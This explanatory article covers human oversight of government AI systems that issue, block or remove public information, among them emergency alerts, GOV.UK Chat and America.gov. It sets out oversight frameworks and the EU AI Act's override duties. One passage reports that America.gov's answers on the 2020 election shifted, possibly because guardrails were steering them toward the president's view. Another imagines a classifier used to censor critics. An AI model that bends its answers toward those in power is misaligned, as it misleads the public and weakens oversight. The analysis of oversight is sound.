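# Human oversight of government AI that controls public information

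## Government systems that control public information, and where people can step in

Public information systems are government systems that issue, block or remove information meant for the public, or use it to answer questions. Examples include an alert system that sends a flood warning to every phone in a valley, a filter that stops people from opening a website, and a chatbot that answers a question about child benefit. Most public information systems are also automated decision systems, in which software either makes the decision or produces a recommendation that an official bases the decision on.

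The software need not be artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the authority that enforces data protection in the EU's own institutions), includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. The difference still matters when something goes wrong, because a keyword search makes the same mistake every time, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may give different answers to the same question.

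Somebody has to be able to step in when a government AI system that controls public information goes wrong, but people disagree about who should do so and when. Some want a named official with the power to override each decision. Others rely on institutions, through approval before launch, audits and a regulator. A third group would let the software act at once and correct its errors later, because delay can also do harm. People also disagree about whether elected leaders should command these systems directly or share that power with bodies they do not control.

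### Four kinds of system

Emergency alert systems issue information to the public. Sensors or forecasters supply data, software or an official compares it with a threshold, and mobile networks broadcast a message to phones in the area. Some of these systems send alerts without human involvement. In December 2025, for example, the conventional seismological software in the US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system automatically warned of a Nevada earthquake that never happened.

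A blocking system stops people from reaching a page without removing it. Internet providers do the blocking, usually from a list that someone else compiles. In Italy, copyright holders submit addresses through a platform called Piracy Shield, and providers must block them within 30 minutes.

A government removes information at the source by deleting or hiding its own page, which then disappears for every reader, whichever provider they use. The Pentagon did this on a large scale in early 2025, when it searched for diversity-related material, partly with software, and also removed pages of ordinary military history.

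The newest of these systems are chatbots that answer questions. The British government launched GOV.UK Chat, which uses Anthropic's Claude models, in its mobile app in May 2026. The app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to switch the chatbot on (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). On September 29, 2026, the United States launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find federal services and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

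### One answer, from instructions to correction

When someone asks GOV.UK Chat how much she can earn before she loses a benefit, developers have already set the rules for the answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that they wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each question, and told the model to rely only on guidance published on GOV.UK. They also chose six criteria for a good answer, including factual accuracy and "reputational safety", and decided that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one. Anyone who changes these rules affects every later answer.

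Outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials have changed a government chatbot's settings. On its first day, the US government's AI chatbot, America.gov, answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing federal assessments that had found none large enough to change the outcome, which contradicted President Trump. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". It was unclear whether officials had altered the settings, according to The Straits Times' report *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

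*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers kept changing. It refused to answer the reporter at about 9:15 that morning and told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, but by the time the article appeared, it was giving the reporter the original answers again. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, offered innocent explanations. He said a question near the edge of what the model treats as "too political" may get different responses by chance, and that Gemini and Grok may handle it differently. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the guardrails might also be steering answers toward what the president wants. The screenshots fit both accounts, and choosing between them would require the chatbot's instructions,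 which users cannot see.

The next stage is data, which for GOV.UK Chat means official web pages. The software filters these to favour authoritative, current pages and then splits them into sections. A search by meaning picks out the sections closest to the question, and a second ranking moves the more current and relevant ones up. Because the model is allowed to draw only on published guidance, it will repeat errors in that guidance even if it follows its instructions perfectly. The obvious place for an official to step in is therefore the page itself, since correcting an outdated page should also correct the answers that depend on it. In an earthquake system, the equivalent step would be to disconnect a faulty sensor.

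At the decision stage, the model in GOV.UK Chat first sorts the message (a greeting, a request for advice, a question the guidance can answer) and picks a type of response from a fixed set. One software check, or guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions before the model drafts an answer from the retrieved sections, and another checks the answer afterwards.

At this point a person might want to override the system, by cancelling or replacing one output, or to stop it altogether. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to rest in a safe state. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examined these rules shortly before the Act was adopted. Overrides are hard to provide for a chatbot. The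 Government Digital Service rules out ad-hoc fixes for particular questions, because the tool covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. An official who objects to one answer therefore has to get the instructions, search or guardrails changed for everybody, or ask for the system to be stopped.

The people who read the logs can seldom rewrite the system themselves, so they will probably have to ask someone who can. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or knowledge. In GOV.UK Chat, automated monitoring starts this process by flagging possible safety and quality problems for human review. The EDPS warns that if designers give a system no way to hand a case over, it may carry on even when it registers high uncertainty.

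Once the answer appears on the user's screen, it is too late for an override. People can then only correct an output already in effect, by sending a message, unblocking something or restoring it. Links to the source pages give the user a chance to catch the mistake, and outsiders catch some as well. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), in Tax Adviser, reported that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax body, tested the chatbot and concluded that its accuracy may still be limited. America.gov may serve some stored answers for up to two hours, so a few users could still see the old text for that long after a fix.

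While a system is stopped, people need a fallback, a manual or simpler procedure to use instead. For GOV.UK Chat, that is mainly the telephone. The government promised in its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026), that helplines would remain available, but the chatbot is also part of a plan to reduce demand on them. If the plan succeeds and departments cut telephone staff to match, the helplines will have less capacity to replace the chatbot as more people come to depend on it.

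### Before, during or after

Human oversight takes three forms, depending on when a person is involved. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With review afterwards, a person examines outputs already in effect and can only correct them. An operator is an official who runs or watches the system while it works, and a reviewer is an official who checks individual outputs before or after they take effect.

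The time a task allows largely determines which oversight arrangement is possible. Answers in the GOV.UK Chat pilots took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when testers simulated a faster response, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. No official could approve each answer at that pace, and the pilot teams instead manually reviewed more than 1,000 pairs of questions and answers. Earthquake alerts leave even less time, since shaking may follow the first tremors within seconds. A flood forecast made a day ahead leaves ample time for an official to approve it. Web page removals also allow time for review in most cases, since a page that has been online for ten years can usually stay up until somebody has read it.

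The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. It accepts that reviewers will check only a sample when there are too many outputs to check them all, but objects that harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer checks an output, and that mistakes outside the sample may stay hidden. Samples can be very small. In the related field of asylum decisions, the British Home Office uses a language model to summarise cases, and its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

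*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers halt, change or override single outputs. Systemic overseers, often developers, look for patterns across many outputs and then redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Under this scheme, a ban on fixes for single questions leaves most repairs of GOV.UK Chat to the systemic layer, where each change takes longer and affects more answers.

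### Why a public message differs from a benefit decision

Much of the writing on human oversight is about decisions that affect one person. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, has a tool that suggests a medical match for people who claim Employment and Support Allowance, and an agent then reviews the case and decides. In a risk assessment cited by Computer Weekly, the department acknowledges that agents might simply accept the suggestion. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Even so, the case has a file, an official who answers for it, and a claimant who knows the result and can contest it.

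No comparable safeguards apply to a chatbot's answer. Under the heading "Appeals and review" in its record of the GOV.UK Chat pilot, the British technology ministry, DSIT, wrote: "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." That is right in the administrative sense, since the tool only summarises guidance. But someone who never applies because a summary was wrong loses money just as someone refused by an official does, and has no decision to appeal.

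A single bad threshold or careless line in a system prompt can also affect all of the channel's users on the same day. Benefit systems can fail in bulk too. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent wrongful debt notices between 2016 and 2019, but each notice went to a named person who had a reason to complain, whereas a misleading public message isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

No one can recall a message that people have already read. A second alert can cancel the first, but by then some people will already be acting on it, and others will have seen only one of the two. Chatbot operators have a harder time correcting mistakes, because an improved answer reaches only people who ask after the change.

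Wrongly withheld information is harder to notice than a false earthquake alert, which people can recognize when the ground does not shake. A removed page looks much like one that never existed, and a reader who meets a blocked address cannot judge whether the block was right without seeing the blocked content. Complaints, the easiest way to find errors, will therefore be scarcest for blocking and removal.

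Overseers may also get their own information from the system they oversee. An emergency manager inside the warning area gets the same false alert as everyone else. A legislator's researcher who wants to know what an agency has published will start with the agency's website or chatbot. If the system has dropped something, the people with the power to object may not know it is missing.

### Five conditions for stepping in

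An official can step in successfully only if she has the authority to act, notices the fault, understands it well enough to choose a remedy, has a control that works in time, and is willing to use it. If any one of these conditions is missing, the fault goes uncorrected.

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, reached a similar list by asking what a person needs in order to reduce risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

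- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option". How much power is enough depends on the setting: a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report the fault.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
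- Self-control means that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk with due regard for everyone affected.

On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. Gaube and colleagues build on this work and break it into practical questions, three about monitoring and two about intervention. The lists correspond roughly as follows.

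| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Causal power | Oversight capability, which includes authority |
| Noticing the fault | Epistemic access; self-control, for attention | Information availability; information detection |
| Understanding enough | Epistemic access | Information interpretation; skills and situation awareness |
| A control that works in time | Causal power | Intervention feasibility |
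| Willingness to use it | Fitting intentions; self-control, for following through | Oversight capability, which includes willingness |

Causal power includes both the technical means to intervene and the authority to do so, which different people in a government office often hold. A technician may have the password but not permission to use it, while the minister who can give permission doesn't know how to operate the system. Time should also be treated as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available for a split second may give no real control. Broadcast alerts normally come close to that extreme.

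Self-control fits the five conditions least well because it involves both staying alert and acting on a decision once made. When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. This is close to authority and leaves out lapses of attention.

Willingness is narrower than fitting intentions, because an official may be willing to use her power and still use it badly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The difference is important for public information because the same control that lets an official correct a chatbot's false statement also lets her suppress a true one. Willingness here therefore has to mean willingness to correct errors, and somebody has to judge what counts as an error. Better job design might help a little. *Design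 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating work makes appropriate intentions more likely, but says designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

Both frameworks are arguments about what oversight requires, and neither includes a test of whether overseers who meet the conditions catch more errors. Sterz and colleagues call for experiments on that kind of question. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework as a planning template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. None of these systems informs the public, but the hiring case revealed a problem that could also affect systems that do. With two formally designated overseers, each could leave the job to the other. Gaube and colleagues therefore list coordination as part of the capability to intervene. In a government agency,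 the five conditions may well be spread over several people. For example, a duty officer might see a false alert, while her director has the authority to cancel it and a contractor runs the server. Even if they meet all the conditions together, the alert stands until they reach one another.

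## The case for an official who can override each decision

If the five conditions are spread across an agency, one remedy is to combine them in one named official who sees each decision, can override it, and answers for the result.

Suppose a national regulator can order websites to remove advertisements for fake medicines. A machine-learning classifier, trained on past orders, scans the web, scores each page and drafts an order for every page that scores above a threshold. Marta, a civil servant, reads the drafts, and no order goes out until she signs it.

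### What a person adds

A classifier might draft an order against a cancer charity whose page reproduces a fake advertisement in full to warn patients about it. Even if the people who wrote the rules never thought of this case, an official who reads the paragraph above the advertisement can reject the draft. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) connects this kind of judgment with individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. A current language model would probably catch this particular mistake, so the argument from context depends on there always being another case that the designers did not foresee.

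Marta can also be held responsible in a way that software cannot. Her name is on the order, the charity can complain about her, and a court can ask her to explain her decision. A score of 0.93 gives the charity no reasons to dispute, but if Marta writes that the page offers unlicensed pills for sale, the charity can answer that it sells nothing. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, proposes contestability as one of three tests of human involvement, alongside controllability and authority. He treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as being as much a part of the system as the technical means of intervention. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the British department that now includes the Government Digital Service, but he writes in a personal capacity.

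The last argument is that a person can refuse. Suppose the minister wants Marta to sign an order against a newspaper that has criticised the health ministry. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and may face prosecution under a later president if they break it. Officials can also expose abuses, as they did with the torture at Abu Ghraib. O'Keefe and his colleagues expect AI systems to lack all of these incentives by default, because governments will want them built to obey and keep secrets, though a legislature could require something else. They also leave open when a human-in-the-loop rule is a valuable way to hold individuals accountable. Requiring Marta's signature gives someone a chance to refuse, but a minister can replace one reluctant official much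 more easily than a whole department.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophical basis for this view comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force but not on what "meaningful" required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these requirements into two conditions on machines, called tracking and tracing, and argue that both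 are necessary.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They borrow its form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For takedown orders, this gives two conditionals:

- If a page advertised fake medicine, the system would order its removal.
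- If a page did not advertise fake medicine, the system would leave it alone.

Both have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, reliably enough for the purpose, so good results so far are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Marta's classifier may likewise be responding to drug names and prices, which occur both in fake advertisements and in warnings about them.

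The "system" in this test includes the people who operate it. Marta and the classifier together can pass the second conditional even if the classifier alone fails it, as long as her reading affects which orders go out. If she signs everything, the result is the same as using the classifier alone. An official who approves drafts can prevent wrongful removals, but even careful reading does not help with the first conditional, because fake advertisements that score below the threshold never reach her.

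Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Marta's office could easily fail this test even if everyone acts in good faith. The developers know that the classifier cannot distinguish a quotation from an offer, but they assume that Marta will catch such cases. Marta knows that she answers for the orders, but a sales presentation has led her to think that the software understands context. Nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and in their own example programmers are in the developers' position and military commanders are in Marta's. They recommend training, and they also think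 that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should make that check possible. Marta could ask for a list of known errors and a set of test pages before she signs her first order.

The theory only partly supports requiring an official at every decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time, so a system in which no official approves each decision might pass both tests if the people who designed and deployed it met the conditions. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. In one of their cases, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and she is plainly responsible. By the same reasoning, a regulator who used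 the classifier to silence critics would be in control of it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter reading, which requires the system to respond to reasons that justify an action, not merely to whatever motivates the person in charge. The censor's classifier would fail that version. The stricter reading is more useful for public information, but someone has to decide which reasons count. The paper also argues that both conditions are harder to meet for agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Such a system may follow its immediate instructions perfectly and still fail to achieve the more distant purposes behind them.

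### Approval and override are different powers

Marta is a human in the loop, which Baum and Laux (2026) call a gate in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. If she could only cancel orders, she would be a human on the loop, which they call a switch. They argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two, although a widely used scale of automation places them only one step apart, with approval at level 5 and a time-limited veto at level 6.

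Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and intervene in it. An overseer can do this without taking part in every decision. Someone who clicks "approve" without thinking is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than someone who approves decisions this way.

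One person can hold both powers, but she would then be checking a process she helps to run, and her closeness to it may impair her judgment. As partial remedies, Baum and Laux suggest an independent overseer at a higher level and software that shows the official where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

If an official must approve each removal order, no pages are taken down while that official is ill. If the official instead has only a switch to stop the AI, every order it drafts goes through during the absence. Requiring approval is therefore safer for people who publish lawful pages. The same requirement would block flood warnings when the official is away, so the case for approving each output is much stronger for removals than for alerts.

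### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal description of this job. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a takedown tool may well fall outside that class, but its duties still work as a job specification. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated as of July 2026, the provider (broadly, the developer) must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Marta's work would then look like this:

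- She understands the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies. She would need to know that the classifier mishandles quotations, and she would need to see daily totals, since a sudden doubling of drafts doesn't show in any single one.
- She remains aware of automation bias. The article mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, and a queue of drafted orders is a clear example.
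- She interprets the output correctly, with whatever tools are available. A score of 0.93 could mean that 93% of similar pages turned out to be illegal, or it could be no more than a ranking.
- She can override or reverse an output, or choose not to use the system in a particular situation. Rejecting a draft is the easy part. To reverse an order that she signed last week, she must be able to withdraw it and get the page restored.
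- She can intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. For takedowns, a safe state presumably means that no new orders go out. Whether earlier removals should also lapse is a harder question, and the article does not settle it.

These are all abilities. The provider must enable Marta to override a bad draft, but Article 14 does not itself oblige her to do so. The duty on automation bias is the weakest, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If Marta's manager expects 200 signed orders a day, a warning in the software manual about over-reliance will not help her much.

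The duty to interpret a system's outputs can also conflict with the duty to resist them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications, reports that the government's impact assessment keeps officers from seeing the sorting rules or the system's analysis, so that neither influences their judgment. This prevents officers from deferring to the analysis, but it also makes it harder for them to notice when the rules have gone wrong.

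Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate in an article otherwise concerned with switches. The rule does not apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology. A regulator could adopt a similar rule for its most serious takedowns, such as orders against news sites, if the second official actually reads the page without knowing the first official's decision.

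The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Marta's regulator could not give the job to an intern who lacks the power to reject a draft. It would also have to monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it had reason to think that even correct use might create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it would have to suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Article 26 does not specify how many staff, how much time per case or what kind of support is necessary, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

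### Making oversight a workable job

Competent people with full authority may still find the work miserable. The 2025 study *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* put twelve people with marking experience, in four groups of three, in charge of an AI system that had graded student tests in psychology or programming. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

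Most participants began by marking every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient, and participants said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. One group felt that a human had to answer for the grades because, as one participant put it, "we can't say it is the AI". A participant who looked only for students the AI might have failed unfairly had a better time than the rest of his group, apparently because he could see the point of the work.

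In a second session, the groups designed paper mock-ups of a better interface. The researchers identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into how the AI reaches its results, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people or the AI. They combined these with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations. For example, the interface might collect borderline cases in one place, or show the AI's average certainty for each type of question or the effect of the overseer's corrections. Some participants wanted a friendly AI character to talk to, but the researchers caution that this could increase bias.

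The groups also moved away from approving each test. Two chose to have only a button to finish the whole task, with no accept-or-reject choice for individual tests, because having to judge every item drew them back into marking. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants an official to approve every decision. Marta could sort her drafts so that charities, newspapers and borderline scores come first, but if the law requires her to sign each order, she can't skip the rest. The findings fit an overseer who has a veto and can choose which cases to review better than one who must approve every case.

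The evidence is thin, though. The participants were students and researchers who had hardly used AI for grading, and they did the task once, briefly. The research team did not test whether the new designs help people catch more errors, and it expects jobs with real-time interventions to raise different problems.

### Present but without influence

The main objection to this view is that a person can be present at every decision without influencing any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves argue that being in the loop is not enough, and quote the weapons analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre on a human whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, and the British parliament's human rights committee have raised similar doubts about government decisions.

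An official who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so may be worse than none. Gaube and colleagues warn that this arrangement creates an illusion of control. The public sees the official's signature and assumes that somebody has considered the order, and if the order proves wrongful, the regulator can blame the official. McClune (2026), in the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, sees another obstacle in the software. The AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but models differ in how much their users can correct them, and a user may have to start again.

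Defenders reply that these problems are a reason to equip the official better, not to remove her. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be deliberately assigned, with training for the role, and that it is effective only if harms become rarer or less severe. Crick adds that a reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on an independent judgment in the time available. By these standards, if Marta is badly equipped, her employer never created the job it advertised, and her case does not show that the job itself is a mistake.

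The reply is fair, but it would require many more staff. If the classifier drafts 2,000 orders a day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the regulator would need about 42 officials working eight hours without a break. Marta alone would have roughly 15 seconds for each draft, about as long as the frustrated markers had for each answer. An agency that bought the software to save staff is unlikely to hire 41 more people to check it.

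The reply also risks being impossible to disprove, since after any failure a defender can say that the official needed better tools. Gaube and colleagues avoid this by accepting that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI models interact. A regulator could likewise work out what a careful decision requires and limit the system to the number of such decisions its staff can make. With five officials, that would mean raising the classifier's threshold until it drafted about 240 orders a day, and accepting that more fake advertisements would stay online.

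## The case for oversight by institutions

Before Marta reads her first draft order, other people have chosen the classifier, set its threshold and decided how many officials will check its work. Supporters of institutional oversight want approval procedures, audits and regulators to focus mainly on those choices.

Green (2022) makes the fullest case for oversight by institutions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that lawmakers let governments use algorithms on condition that a person supervises them, but seldom ask whether people can do this.

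### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He studied only the human judgment made when an algorithm produces a particular result, which is Marta's job.

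Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a "solely" automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fourteen documents require human discretion. Canada's directive, for instance, requires a human to have the final say on federal decisions that are likely to have a high impact. The developer of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, tells staff to override the score when their professional judgment differs.

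The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, because an agency could satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click a button. None defines the word precisely. Green identifies three requirements in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information without relying on its advice.

A rule like Article 22 would do little to protect public information, since issuing a false flood warning or removing a web page is not a decision about a named person. European law does cover removed content, but Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that the EU's copyright directive and its Digital Services Act let online platforms remove material automatically and require review by a qualified human only when someone complains. If a government followed the same model, nobody would review the removal of a page unless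 a reader noticed it was gone and complained.

### Why Green thinks the requirement does harm

Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. He cites research in which people, including experts, accept bad algorithmic advice and reject good advice. Police officers have trusted false facial recognition matches, and judges who depart from risk scores often do so to detain more people. The three elements of "meaningful" review don't solve the problem, because explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

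He also sees a contradiction in asking staff to check the predictions of an algorithm that the agency bought because it predicts better than they do. Judging someone else's prediction may be harder than making one's own.

This applies less to Marta than to a judge, because she can read the cancer charity's page and see that it is a warning, while nobody can verify on the day of sentencing whether a defendant will be arrested again. Green himself mentions an evaluation of the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its mistakes. His evidence is a good reason to test human reviewers before relying on them, but it doesn't show that all of them will fail.

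Green also objects that a human check makes bad systems seem legitimate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may, the judge's discretion does not address doubts about its accuracy.

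The human check also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and disciplined the officers. He himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, they are more responsible than the detectives.

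Better reviewers would not answer this second objection. Suppose a government uses a classifier to find articles that criticise it, and careful officials discard every false match. The system would then censor more accurately, and the officials' approval would make it harder to argue that the system should not exist.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Twenty years before Green, the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis gave a more general reason to look beyond the individual reviewer in their paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). A benefits clerk or police officer used to decide how a general rule applied to the person in front of her. When software takes over that decision, most of the discretion passes to the people who design the system.

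In Marta's agency, thirty inspectors might once have had thirty slightly different ideas of what counts as advertising a medicine. Now whoever labels the training examples and sets the threshold decides this for the whole country. An auditor who examined only Marta's signatures would miss the most important decisions. The developers of GOV.UK Chat made a similar choice when they included "reputational safety" in their criteria for a good answer, since somebody had to decide what that means when accurate guidance embarrasses a department.

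If discretion has moved, oversight has to cover whoever now holds it, which may include people outside the government. The officials who write a chatbot's system prompt control only part of its behaviour, and the rest depends on how a company such as Anthropic or Google trained the model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing AI agents but have few of the tools they need. It calls for developers and the organisations that deploy agents to take on much more of the work.

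### Written justification, then public approval

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it for high-stakes decisions. He does not want to abolish human oversight or ban government algorithms.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm. Some uses should be ruled out however accurate the algorithm is, and Green gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that many critics would prohibit. For everything else, whether the use is justified depends on both how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

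| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

Earthquake alerts from well-tested software would probably belong at the bottom left, where Green accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse. A keyword search that picks out historical web pages for deletion belongs at the top right. Under this scheme, the Pentagon would have had to choose the pages by hand.

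For an algorithm to count as trustworthy under Green's test, the agency must show that it is accurate and fair at the task in question, and must be open about its source code, training data and development. The companies behind today's leading chatbots do not publish all their training data, so on a strict reading neither GOV.UK Chat nor America.gov could pass. A government that adopted the test would have to relax the openness requirement or stop using commercial language models for high-stakes tasks.

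If people are to work with the algorithm, the report must also contain evidence that they can do so. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap to run, and then with the officials who would do the job. Marta's employer could hide 50 warnings that quote fake advertisements among her drafts and count how many she catches when she has 15 seconds a page and when she has ten minutes. None of the policies in Green's survey required such a test before launch. The agency would also need a plan to monitor the algorithm's use after launch, for example by tracking overrides, because officials can change how they use it over time.

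In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. Departments submit reports on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the reports at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version takes account of them.

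This would change who has to explain a failure. If Marta missed an error while handling 2,000 drafts a day, her director would have to explain why he had certified that she could cope. Green would still hold operators responsible, but only for what anyone could reasonably expect of them.

The procedure is a proposal, and Green offers no evidence that agencies that follow it make fewer mistakes. He also admits that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation in such decisions. A council could approve a harmful system as easily as a minister could, particularly if most voters like it.

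### Deciding what the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price also criticise governments that add a person without much thought, but they start by asking what the person is supposed to do. They warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker falls into it by noticing that software handles unusual cases badly, adding a person who handles them well, and expecting the combination to have the strengths of both. In practice, the combination has problems of its own, such as a person who stops paying attention because the software is usually right.

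They distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop may serve:

- Corrective: she catches errors and bias, and adapts the result to unusual situations.
- Resilience: she takes over or stops the system when it breaks down.
- Justificatory: she gives reasons that make the decision more acceptable.
- Dignitary: she spares people the indignity of having a machine decide about them.
- Accountability: she is someone to hold responsible.
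- Stand-in: she represents human involvement, or shows that somebody has done something about a concern.
- Friction: she slows the process down.
- "Warm body": her presence preserves a human job.
- Interface: she helps people deal with the system.

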